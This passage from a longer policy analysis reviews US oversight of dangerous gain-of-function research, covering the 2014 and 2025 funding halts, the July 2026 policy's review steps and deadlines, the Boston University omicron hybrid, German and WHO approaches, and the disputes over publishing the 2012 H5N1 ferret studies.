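Funders can also act quickly. NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research on 7 May 2025, two days after the president ordered a halt. Congress is slower. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) mentions bills to restrict gain-of-function research in two successive Congresses, but none of the bills had become law.

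A grant that is already running is harder to stop, because the funder has also agreed to its terms. When NIH suspended projects in 2025, it promised to act consistently with the terms of their grants. It has since given itself more discretion to end grants. According to Harvard Medical School, new awards issued since October 2025 include a term that lets NIH end them, as far as the law allows, if they no longer serve its priorities.

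The main weakness of this approach is that it can't stop research that someone else pays for. The July 2026 policy partly addresses this by requiring any institution that receives federal money for life sciences to check all its research against the definitions, whoever pays for it. Each year, the institution must also report DGOF projects with other backers to its main federal funder. The policy encourages the institution to stop such projects but does not require it to. A company with no federal money does not have to report anything, although the US government warns that ignoring the policy may count against the company in future applications for grants and contracts.

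Rules made this way are also easy to undo. Universities had already drawn up plans to comply with the 2024 policy when President Trump ordered its replacement.

### The pause of 2014 to 2017

The White House announced the first halt on 17 October 2014, after accidents at US government laboratories that year. Scientific American reported that the accidents at CDC had revived the argument over the ferret experiments. If those laboratories could lose track of dangerous samples, critics could reasonably doubt that others would always contain an enhanced virus. Marc Lipsitch, who had published his estimate of the danger that year, called the pause "really excellent news".

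The funding pause applied to work that would enhance influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. NIH still considered the work it was suspending to be valuable. In a statement reprinted in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, the agency said it had funded such studies because they helped to assess which new viruses might cause a pandemic.

The White House refused to fund new projects and asked researchers to voluntarily stop existing ones, regardless of who funded them. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the ferret studies, said he would start nothing new and would consult NIH about experiments already under way, according to NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014).

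When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said that it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since allowed ten of them to proceed. Five of the ten concerned influenza and five MERS. The MERS projects show why researchers asked for exemptions. Doctors had first identified MERS in people only in 2012, and ordinary laboratory mice did not catch it. Scientists wanted a strain that made mice ill so they could test drugs and vaccines, but producing one meant making the virus more harmful to a mammal.

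The government set no end date for the pause, but tied it to a process in which the NSABB would give advice, the National Academies would hold public discussions, and officials would then write a policy. The NSABB delivered its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance to agencies in January 2017. In December 2017, the health department adopted its review framework and NIH lifted the pause, three years and two months after it began. *The Verge* reported in *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) that proposals to make viruses more dangerous would now need an extra layer of review.

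The pause also relied on NIH to decide which of its own projects were covered. In mid-2016 a committee of NIH scientists considered proposed coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how members privately discussed whether the project needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions and let it proceed. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group, has long criticized this research, but it based its account on the committee's emails. Whether the decision broke the rules depends on whether the bat relatives of SARS viruses that the Wuhan team studied count as SARS viruses, which the pause named.

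### The order of May 2025 and the suspended projects

Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. In the meantime, agencies were to suspend DGOF research in the United States and stop funding it in countries of concern or those with inadequate oversight.

NIH carried out the order in two steps. In its *Implementation Update* of 7 May, it refused new applications and told grant holders to look for dangerous projects among their own. As of 9 May, NIH was the only agency that had issued instructions, according to the Congressional Research Service. A second notice, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) of 18 June, put the suspensions into effect and gave institutions 12 days to finish searching. It also covered collaborations that NIH supported but did not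 fund. Unlike the agencies in 2014, NIH refused to consider exceptions for any project it judged to be DGOF research.

In July NIH suspended about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group (2025), a research and advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards in ten states. NIH had flagged twelve of these under the outcome covering drug resistance and evasion of detection. The group argued that most of the 22 used standard methods to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and that some were meant to weaken the bacterium. Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, so delaying this work could also lead to deaths. The journal *Science* obtained a letter in which Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

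NIH and its critics disagree about how the list was made. The Washington Post reported that Memoli had overruled agency experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that those experts considered safe. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said it had asked staff at its infectious disease institute for every project that "could potentially" meet the definition of DGOF research. According to NIH, the staff drew up that list, then "inappropriately" decided which projects were DGOF research and removed the rest, so Memoli ordered them to submit the full list.

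The June notice weakens this defence. In it, NIH told researchers that it would suspend projects "meeting the definition" of DGOF research. Staff had tried to determine which projects met that definition, but NIH then suspended work that only might meet it. Suspending possible DGOF research can be justified if the halt is temporary and officials quickly sort the projects, but they did not sort them quickly.

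ASM (2025), the microbiology society, protested to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions would slow the development of treatments and diagnostic tests. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reported that opponents of gain-of-function research disliked the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public but almost no virology. Richard Ebright, the molecular biologist who had opposed ending the 2012 pause, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition. He accused the officials in charge of virology grants of having "simply nullified the executive order" by failing to report these projects.

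Ebright inferred a motive from a result, and NIH staff may have read the definition differently. But both complaints could be right, because a list can include harmless tuberculosis studies and still miss dangerous virus experiments, especially if each group of officials applies its own standard.

### Ten months late

The 120 days ended on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. The discussions he knew of had mostly been about how much of the reviews the public would see and whether officials could waive the ban, particularly for national security. NIH dropped Nickels and another outside adviser, Edward Hammond, in August. Hammond said that the White House had asked for his dismissal and that he had already intended to resign over the direction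 of the policy. Britschgi suggested that the policy was late because the responsible officials were busy with other work, such as the administration's AI policy, which OSTP was also writing.

OSTP approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, 321 days after the deadline, and the White House released it on 28 July. It bans funding for DGOF research in the United States as well as in China and other countries of concern. Ebright had feared that it would restrict only the foreign research. The drafters compromised on the questions that Nickels described. The new federal review body must report its recommendations publicly each year, but it may leave out sensitive information. Agencies can ask for a faster review in an emergency or for national security, but the policy contains no written waiver for research that meets the DGOF definition.

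### The timetable of the July 2026 policy

The policy took effect in stages, counted from its issue on 20 July.

| Deadline | Date | Required step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 18 October 2026 | Agencies establish a single federal review body | Unclear |
| 120 days | 17 November 2026 | Funding agencies issue guidance to institutions | NIH's guidance still awaited in late November |
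| 120 days | 17 November 2026 | Officials list the foreign entities of concern | Unclear; they need publish the list only "as appropriate" |
| 180 days | 16 January 2027 | Institutions set up review committees, name a contact person and train researchers | Not yet due |
| 180 days | 16 January 2027 | Agencies write the new terms into every life sciences grant and contract | Not yet due |

Cobb instead counts the days from the policy's release, which would move the guidance deadline to 25 November. That date has also passed. NIH did publish guidance in November on a related policy covering orders for synthetic DNA.

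The policy gives conflicting deadlines for guidance. One passage gives department heads 180 days to "promulgate implementation guidance", while a later one gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. The drafters may have meant two documents, with instructions for universities due in November and each department's changes to its own procedures and grant terms due in January. But both passages use the word "guidance", and an agency that missed the 120-day deadline can argue that it is still on time under the 180-day one.

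NIH announced that the suspension would end only when agencies had published their guidance and the government had set up its review mechanisms. Without the guidance, the projects stay suspended even if the review body already exists.

Even then, their work would not restart at once. NIH would process the suspended projects under the new rules, and any it classed as potential DGOF research would need a review, which should take up to 90 days. If the last guidance came out on 16 January 2027 and a project went to review the same day, a 90-day review would end around 16 April. A laboratory suspended in July 2025 would by then have waited 21 months, more than a third of a five-year grant. It would probably wait longer, because its university would first have to form a committee and assess the project.

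### How the two halts differed

| | 2014–17 | From May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin |
| Effects | Worse disease, or spread among mammals through the air | Seven outcomes, if the harm to society could be significant |
| Existing projects | 21 halted | About 40 suspended, and another 172 flagged |
| Exemptions | Ten projects | NIH accepted no requests |
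| Condition for ending | Expert advice and public discussion, then a new policy | A new policy, then agency guidance and a review body |
| Time taken | Three years and two months | 19 months by early December 2026, and continuing |

NIH exempted nearly half of the projects halted in 2014, which suggests that even a definition limited to three kinds of virus stopped a good deal of work that the government wanted done. The 2025 definition was much broader and so was likely to stop more of this work, but researchers had no way to have such mistakes corrected. An exemption process also carries a risk, because officials who favour the research can use it to keep dangerous projects going. Publishing each exemption with its reasons would reduce that risk and take little effort.

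Neither halt had a reliable end date. In 2014 the government made the pause depend on an inquiry that it accepted would take a long time. The 2025 order set a deadline, but when OSTP missed it, the suspension continued. This held up researchers' work but had no consequences for the late officials. A future order could release low-risk projects automatically if the government fails to publish its rules on time. That would give officials a reason to finish, but it would also tempt opponents of the restriction to stall.

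The scientists affected in 2014 worked on the viruses at the centre of the dispute, and most had expected the argument for two years. Many of those affected in 2025 were bacteriologists who had played no part in it. Virologists could plan around a pause on three named groups of viruses by moving staff to other work, but tuberculosis laboratories had little warning. Treatment Action Group also warned of lost jobs. Grants usually pay the salaries of junior researchers, who may not be able to wait a year and a half for an experiment to restart.

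### Research in countries of concern

When the 2025 halt began, NIH suspended dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) projects at American institutions but terminated those run by foreign institutions in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. Termination is harsher because the project would have to compete for a new grant, while a suspended project keeps its grant and may resume.

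The July 2026 policy extends the rule beyond dangerous experiments. It bars federal money for any life sciences research in a country of concern, and for research anywhere else outside the United States by a person or institution of concern. The policy's definition of life sciences includes genomics and drug research. It also bars funding for purely computational work that involves such an entity, though it does not otherwise restrict computational research. 虎嗅网 describes the policy as barring funds for researchers in China, among other countries. If so, the government could no longer pay for even a safe study of rice genes there. A 2022 US law was narrower. It barred the health department from funding work in such countries on potential pandemic pathogens or select agents.

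Research in other countries remains eligible for funding. If the research could reasonably pose a threat to health, the economy or security, the funding agency must first assess that threat and the foreign institution's ability to supervise the work. The head of the agency decides whether a country's oversight is adequate, and the only criterion the policy gives is a comparison with US standards.

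It may also be hard to tell when a project is partly foreign. Under NIH's existing rules, a project has a foreign component if a significant part of the science takes place abroad. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH said in May 2026 that co-authorship with foreign scientists usually qualifies. If NIH applies the same test to the new bar, an American team could lose its funding because a colleague in a country of concern did part of the analysis.

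The best argument for the bar is that an American funder cannot check what happens in a laboratory whose government will not cooperate. NIH paid for research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit organisation in New York. In 2022 it ended the institute's part of the grant because the institute had not handed over laboratory notebooks that NIH had requested. A ban at home would also achieve little if researchers could use federal money to have the same experiment done abroad. ASM opposes much of the policy, but its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the international rules were a step towards bringing the rest of the world up to American standards.

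That benefit is more likely in countries that remain eligible for grants, because they have something to gain by improving. Where the US government refuses all funding, it gives up its influence. When the influenza pause ended in 2013, US-funded researchers abroad still waited for NIH's rules. A Chinese laboratory without American money has no such reason to wait, and its own government can fund the work. The United States may also learn less about new animal viruses, since many of the bats that carry relatives of the SARS virus live in China.

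Before the policy came out, Ebright, who wants tighter controls everywhere, told Britschgi that DGOF research is "just as dangerous" when Americans do it at home. His objection applies to relying on the foreign rule alone, and the domestic ban addresses it.

NIH has cut off a project's funding and later restored it for all but the most disputed work. It suspended the EcoHealth grant in 2020 under pressure from President Trump, then restarted a smaller version three years later. Science's *NIH restarts bat virus grant suspended 3 years ago* reports that the new award was worth $576,000 a year and left out the experiments that combined parts of different bat viruses.

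The government could have applied the same idea to countries of concern by keeping the limits of the 2022 law and allowing low-risk research to continue. But a funder can tell safe projects from dangerous ones only if it knows what a laboratory is doing. The proposal is probably enough to judge a study of rice genes, but NIH would need access to the records to judge work on a collection of bat viruses. The Wuhan institute's refusal to provide its notebooks is a good reason not to fund such work there.

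## Reviewing projects one at a time

A funder that does not want to ban a whole field has to judge projects individually. In dual-use review, scientists and officials ask before an experiment starts what it could produce, how much harm an accident or misuse could do, and whether the expected benefit justifies the risk. They can approve the project, require changes or reject it. The US government has designed four versions of this procedure since 2014. All four depend on someone close to the project recognising that it needs a review, and the best-known disputes have been about projects that nobody referred for one.

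### A borderline proposal under the 2026 policy

Take the earlier example of a university team that wants to adapt a respiratory virus to mice in order to test vaccines. The project probably counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, so it would need a federal review. The United States Government policy of July 2026 would take the proposal through these steps:

1. **Attestation.** Before applying, the lead scientist decides whether the project meets either DGOF definition and confirms the decision in writing.
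2. **First analysis.** Because this project may meet one, the scientist and the university's institutional review entity (IRE) compare its risks and benefits before sending the application. The IRE must have at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to judge the work, and none may have a conflict of interest.
3. **Certification.** A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The university also attests that the scientist has classified the project correctly.
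4. **Agency check.** If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, its staff review the attestation and look for risks that the applicants missed.
5. **Full assessment.** The agency asks the scientist and the IRE for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to include any changes needed to keep the experiment from becoming DGOF research. It may also restrict access to the laboratory, tighten computer security or require the team to warn journals before submitting a paper.
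6. **Federal review.** The independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single panel for all agencies, studies the documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
7. **Yearly review.** If the agency funds the project, the plan becomes a condition of the grant. The IRE checks at least once a year that the team is following it, and the agency must approve any changes.
8. **Stopping.** If the work may have become DGOF research, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify the IRE, the university's official and the agency within 24 hours.

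The last step also applies to projects that never went to the panel. If work that seemed harmless begins to look like potential DGOF research, the scientist must stop, carry out the first analysis with the IRE and inform the agency, but the policy sets no deadline for doing so.

Splitting the assessment in two saves effort for both applicants and the panel. If an agency funds one application in five, most applicants with borderline projects will write only the shorter analysis. The panel sees only proposals with a real chance of being funded.

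The first step matters most, because a scientist who wrongly answers "no" sends the proposal through ordinary review. If one in five scientists with borderline projects made this mistake and agency staff caught half of the errors, one borderline project in ten would bypass the panel, however good its members were. Answering "yes" brings more paperwork and months of waiting, but scientists who make a false attestation can lose federal funding for up to five years. Cautious scientists may therefore send the panel many harmless projects, while a few overconfident ones may not send any of theirs.

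At the federal stage, the panel makes a "final recommendation", but the agency makes the decision. An agency cannot fund DGOF research, although the policy does not specify whether it can overrule the panel on whether a project counts as DGOF research. The rule for faster reviews is circular because agency heads can ask for an emergency or national security review within 30 days only if the project's potential benefits exceed its risks, which is a large part of what the panel is supposed to assess.

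### How the procedure developed

Under the 2014 policy, a university or other institution with federal life sciences funding had to set up an institutional review entity (IRE) if it worked with any of 15 listed agents and toxins, although its existing biosafety committee could serve as the IRE. The IRE decided whether a project was dual-use research of concern (DURC). If it was, the IRE and the researcher wrote a plan to reduce the risk, and the funding agency had to approve the plan. NIH officials told GAO that between late 2017 and mid-2024 their agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents.

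In 2017 the health department added a review, above the funding agency, for projects involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The 2024 policy would have joined the two systems. Under guidance from the United States Government (2024), scientists were to check first whether a project belonged in Category 2, which covered pathogens with pandemic potential, and then whether it belonged in Category 1, which covered misuse of listed agents. The funding agency would have reviewed both kinds of project, and the whole department would also have reviewed those in Category 2. The National Science Foundation is not part of a larger department, so it would have done both reviews itself.

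| | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who first spots the project | Researcher | Funding agency | Researcher | Researcher |
| Local review | IRE | No new local step | IRE | IRE |
| Federal review | Funding agency approves the plan | Health department group | Funding agency, plus the department for Category 2 | Funding agency, then the ITPRB |
| Who decides on funding | Funding agency | Funding agency | Funding agency | Funding agency, which may not fund DGOF research |
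| Outcome | Replaced | Four projects referred | Replaced before it took effect | Review body's status unclear in early December |

The main change in 2026 is that the federal panel serves the whole government, so two agencies should no longer reach different conclusions about similar projects. The panel is to include officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies can give it information. It will write its own review criteria, whereas the 2017 framework set the criteria in advance.

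### Four projects in seven years

Under the 2017 framework, staff at a funding agency decided whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If they thought so, they referred it to a group of health department officials, who applied eight criteria. The research had to be scientifically sound and ethically justifiable, its benefits had to justify its risks, and there had to be no safer method available that would answer the question equally well. The group also considered whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether the laboratory could work safely and respond to accidents, whether the researchers would publish responsibly, and whether the type of grant allowed continuing supervision. The group then made a recommendation, which the agency did not have to follow.

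By July 2025 the group had received only four projects, all from NIH. The first two, referred in 2018, involved bird flu. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department office that coordinated the reviews, describes one as a study of how H7N9 viruses could spread through the air and the other as a study of transmission in mammals in *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. NIH had first funded both in 2013, and the 2014 pause had stopped them. The group recommended changes to two of the four projects, apparently these, to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, but found no feasible safer way to answer the same question. NIH allowed both to continue, and its support for them has since ended.

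Official accounts conflict on the third project, which was referred in 2019. In a January 2023 audit, GAO reported that the group had found this influenza project acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. According to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, however, the group found the enhanced-pathogen part of the project unacceptable as proposed. In both accounts, NIH did not fund that part. The group rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in the fourth project, referred in 2024, and NIH funded no part of that proposal.

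If ASPR's account is right, the group turned down the disputed part of two of the four projects it reviewed, so it did not simply approve whatever it was sent. It is less clear why it reviewed so few. Researchers may seldom have proposed such work, or may have redesigned it to avoid a review. NIH's infectious disease institute had an internal committee that told applicants they could change or remove the part that would trigger department-level review. Projects changed this way would not be among the four, even though the procedure had made them safer. But the number would also be low if staff failed to refer projects that should have been reviewed, as critics believe they did with the bat coronavirus experiments in Wuhan.

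Congress had ordered the 2023 audit in its coronavirus relief act of 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. GAO found that the framework never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people could read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". Officials at the health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed that a clearer standard would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were already clear, but their infectious disease institute had written extra guidance telling staff to refer a project if in doubt, which was sensible but suggests that the original wording was not enough.

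The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reached similar conclusions in 2023, after NIH asked it to examine the policies. It recommended extending review to pathogens less lethal than those the framework covered, ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, and having researchers and their institutions screen projects before the funding agency did. The 2026 policy follows the last recommendation, which adds another opportunity to notice dangerous work but relies more heavily on people with a stake in the outcome of the review.

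### The Boston University case

In October 2022 a team at Boston University posted a study of why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease than earlier strains. The researchers made a hybrid of omicron and an early strain and tested it in mice that are unusually vulnerable to the virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, while omicron killed none and the early strain killed all. Some newspapers reported that the university had created a deadlier form of COVID-19.

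The university rejected those reports, arguing that the study was not gain-of-function research because the hybrid was less dangerous than the early strain. The work had taken place at biosafety level 3, and the university's biosafety committee, which includes local residents, and the city's public health commission had approved it.

Officials at NIH's infectious disease institute had a different complaint, that the team had not told them about this experiment even though the study acknowledged the institute's grants. They said they would have wanted to discuss beforehand whether it needed a federal review. The university replied that it had no duty to tell them, because it had paid for the experiment itself and the NIH grants had only helped develop the tools.

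Both descriptions of the virus are accurate, because the hybrid was more lethal to mice than omicron but less lethal than the early strain. The choice of comparison also affected the answer in Gryphon's risk assessment. The mice die so easily that an 80% death rate is little evidence of how lethal the virus would be in people. Critics worried that a hybrid might combine omicron's ability to infect people who were already immune with the severity of the early strain. The mouse results could not rule that out, and the team could not have known them in advance.

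The case is better evidence of a weakness in the procedure than of a dangerous experiment. The scientists and their university decided for themselves that the federal review did not apply, and a review would have delayed their own work. The existing rules gave outsiders few ways to step in. The COVID-19 virus was not among the 15 agents in the 2014 policy. Certain hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus had been select agents since November 2021, as GAO notes, but the Boston hybrid combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus.

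The 2026 policy would only partly close this gap. The ITPRB reviews only proposals for federal funding, so it would not review an experiment the university funded itself. If the university concluded that the experiment was potential DGOF research, its federal funder would learn of it from the annual report, possibly after the team had finished. If the university concluded, as in 2022, that the hybrid was no more dangerous than its parent, it would not have to report the experiment at all.

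Local committees present a similar problem. Their members know the laboratory, its equipment and its staff, which helps them judge whether the team can work safely. But the applicant may also be a colleague who will one day review their own projects. The 2026 policy bars members with a conflict of interest from an IRE but only encourages universities to include people from the local community. A university can therefore comply with a committee made up entirely of its own scientists.

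### Secret reasons and slow decisions

The health department did not publish the names or qualifications of the officials who reviewed projects under the 2017 framework, or how they applied the criteria. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who had argued that such research was too dangerous, protested in the *Washington Post* in 2019 that the government had approved the two bird flu projects without publishing its reasons. ASPR does not release proposals that NIH declines to fund, so researchers also cannot learn from the refusals what the reviewers considered too dangerous.

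Officials gave GAO some good reasons for secrecy: staff had received threats because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research, reviewers needed to speak candidly, and unfunded proposals contained ideas that competitors could steal. The department could still describe the reviewers' expertise and explain how it judges a laboratory's safety record, as GAO recommended. NIH already does something similar for ordinary grant reviews.

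GAO's 2026 report found that health agencies gave the White House information about risk reviews that they did not publish. Food and Drug Administration officials said nothing required them to publish it, but staff at ASPR and the CDC supported releasing totals, such as how many projects their agencies had refused because of risk. The Department of Health and Human Services neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to publish more, but promised to be open about the scope of the research once a new policy was in place.

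If the ITPRB's yearly public reports gave only the number of approvals and refusals, applicants would learn little from them. A short explanation of each type of decision would be more helpful and need not reveal experimental details. The United States Government policy also requires the panel to "provide the names" of its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but it does not specify who will receive the names.

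Delay is harder to avoid, and it affects safe projects as well as dangerous ones. The two bird flu projects stopped in 2014 and were not reviewed until 2018. The new panel may soon face a much longer queue, because NIH has suspended about 40 projects and flagged another 172 awards. If all 212 went to the panel at once, it would have to review more than two a day, including weekends, to finish within 90 days. Many may not need a review, but the 2017 group received only four projects in more than seven years.

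The United States Government says the policy will streamline oversight and is not meant to impede basic or applied research. That is plausible for a project that previously faced separate dual-use and pandemic reviews. But the earlier policies exempted or did not cover the tuberculosis laboratories, so any review is an additional one for them. Publishing early decisions on common types of experiment would let universities settle similar cases themselves and leave the panel more time for unfamiliar ones.

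### NIH's draft biosafety policy

Universities also have institutional biosafety committees, which decide what precautions an experiment needs. NIH's guidelines currently require these committees to review work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards in laboratory research, including toxins, natural microbes that cause human disease, and genetically modified cells and organisms. The new policy would not cover genetically modified plants, which the current guidelines do. An institution with any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its biomedical research on biohazards, whoever paid for it.

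The draft sorts research into three levels of review:

- NIH and the local committee must both approve work on new, emerging or animal-borne agents that have no established containment level, and first requests to handle a highly dangerous agent under lighter precautions.
- The full local committee must approve most other work with dangerous agents and many experiments with genetically modified organisms.
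- One committee member or a small group can approve lower-risk work, such as research with well-characterised cell lines. NIH does not permit this shortcut under the current guidelines.

Each committee would need at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution. An institution with level 3 or level 4 laboratories would also have to appoint a biosafety officer to the committee. Members could answer questions about their own projects but could not take part in approving them. Approval would last up to three years. The institution would give NIH a written assurance that it complied with the policy, replacing the present annual registration. NIH would renew the assurance at least every four years.

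The draft would also make local review much easier for outsiders to follow. Since June 2025, NIH has required committees to post their meeting minutes. The draft would add accident reports, which the public can now get only through a freedom of information request. Institutions would have to notify NIH of suspected laboratory infections and other serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. They could also report near-misses confidentially to a new national data centre. NIH would not use these voluntary reports to punish an institution unless someone was infected or the agent escaped into the environment. Over time, the centre could supply some of the data on human error that Gryphon lacked.

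A hybrid like the one made in Boston might count as a new agent under the draft, in which case NIH would have to approve its containment level even if the university paid for the work. That rule would have alerted NIH to the Boston experiment beforehand. But NIH would be reviewing how to handle the virus safely, and it could approve the precautions without considering whether anyone should make the virus. The IRE would consider that question, and it needs no outside members, even though the biosafety committee needs two. The final policy would take effect six months after publication.

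### Germany and the WHO framework

In Germany, review of dual-use research is mostly advisory. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, asked research institutions to set up ethics committees for security-relevant research, and many have done so. The committees advise scientists in every discipline, so they can also consider work such as a surveillance technology. Their reviews are not limited to listed pathogens or to projects with particular funders. They rely largely on researchers to bring them difficult cases, and their advice is usually not binding.

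In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, recommended a stricter system in which the law would require scientists to consult a national commission before starting DURC. Parliament did not adopt the proposal. Germany's constitution protects freedom of research but does not rule out compulsory checks, and German law already requires official permission for high-containment laboratories that do genetic engineering, including private ones. Scientists may be more willing to seek advice from a committee that cannot stop their projects. But when consultation is voluntary, scientists who are sure their work is safe need not ask, and they are the most likely to make the mistake described by the unilateralist's curse.

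In September 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) published a global framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. The WHO asks governments, funders, institutions, publishers and scientists to assess the risks of research at every stage, from the first idea to publication. A funder might then catch a risk that a university had missed, and a journal might catch one that both had missed. Each country decides which experiments to review and who should review them. In the 2021 Global Health Security Index, 94% of the 195 countries covered had no national oversight of dual-use research. Because the framework is voluntary, a government can endorse it without giving anyone the power to refuse a project.

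## Deciding whether to publish dangerous results

Reviewers who assess an experiment before it starts have to predict its results, and some results turn out to be more dangerous than anyone expected. Other dangerous results come from projects that nobody reviewed. Scientists, editors and governments then have to decide who may read about the work. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the journal is often "the final filter".

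They have four options:

- Publishing in full lets other scientists check the result and use it, for example to look for the same changes in wild viruses. It also gives the method to anyone who wants to misuse it.
- Redacting the paper means publishing the conclusion without the method or key data. This warns people of a danger without explaining how to create it, but health laboratories can't look for changes that the paper leaves out.
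- Restricting the full version to vetted readers would give those laboratories the details, provided that someone can choose the readers and stop them from passing the paper on.
- Withholding the paper hides the finding from potential attackers, but also from people who could develop a defence or who might repeat the experiment without realising the danger.

### The H5N1 papers

In autumn 2011, Ron Fouchier submitted his ferret study to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the editors saw that someone could use the results to make a weapon and arranged a special review. The papers went to the NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board.

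In December the board unanimously recommended redaction. It said both papers could report that H5N1 could become transmissible among mammals, but should omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. Explaining their reasons in a *Science* article, which the National Academies reprinted, the board's members called the advice unprecedented in the life sciences and the potential harm "of unusually high magnitude". The advice was not binding, but Butler reports in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that both journals agreed to it in principle, provided that the US government set up a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them.

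At the WHO consultation in Geneva in February 2012, the 22 participants, mainly influenza researchers, read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They decided redaction was "not viable". Nobody had a practical way to share the missing details quickly and legally across many countries. Both teams had used familiar techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the redacted versions left out. The group also thought laboratories monitoring wild H5N1 needed the data. It favoured full publication, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety.

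Influenza researchers had a professional interest in publication, and the meeting did not consider the wider risks and benefits of the work. But its practical objection to redaction did not depend on that interest. The US government never set up the sharing system the journals had asked for.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It questioned the authors, saw unpublished data on wild viruses and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

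The members disagreed about what Fouchier's paper showed. The majority thought the changes it described did not make a virus both highly lethal and airborne, so the paper would not help anyone misuse the work soon. The minority thought the new virus appeared as harmful as its wild parent, and called the data "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently. The majority feared redaction would damage cooperation with other countries, which might think the United States was withholding information that could protect them.

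In April 2012, NIH Director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board had different manuscripts and more evidence in March, so its reversal does not prove that the December advice was a mistake. Because some of that evidence was secret, outsiders could not judge whether it justified the change.

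### An export licence for a manuscript

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many Dutch officials wanted to block publication but had no other legal means of doing so.

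The permit requirement came from a 2009 EU regulation on goods and technology with both civil and military uses. Emailing technical information outside the EU can count as an export under the regulation, and its list of controlled items includes highly pathogenic H5 viruses. It exempts "basic scientific research" and information already "in the public domain". According to Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, no European government had previously required a scientist to get a permit before submitting a manuscript to an international journal. The maximum penalty for breaking the rule was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

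Fouchier said he was prepared to publish without a permit (Scudellari, *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?*). He applied under protest after the government held a closed meeting with scientists and security experts, and he received the permit on 27 April. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, still challenged the requirement.

In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled that neither exemption applied. The court found that the study went beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish it as evidence that it was new. It considered creating an airborne H5N1 virus a practical goal and so not basic research, and said researchers could not decide for themselves what counted as basic. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation was meant to prevent the spread of weapons. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar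 H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit.

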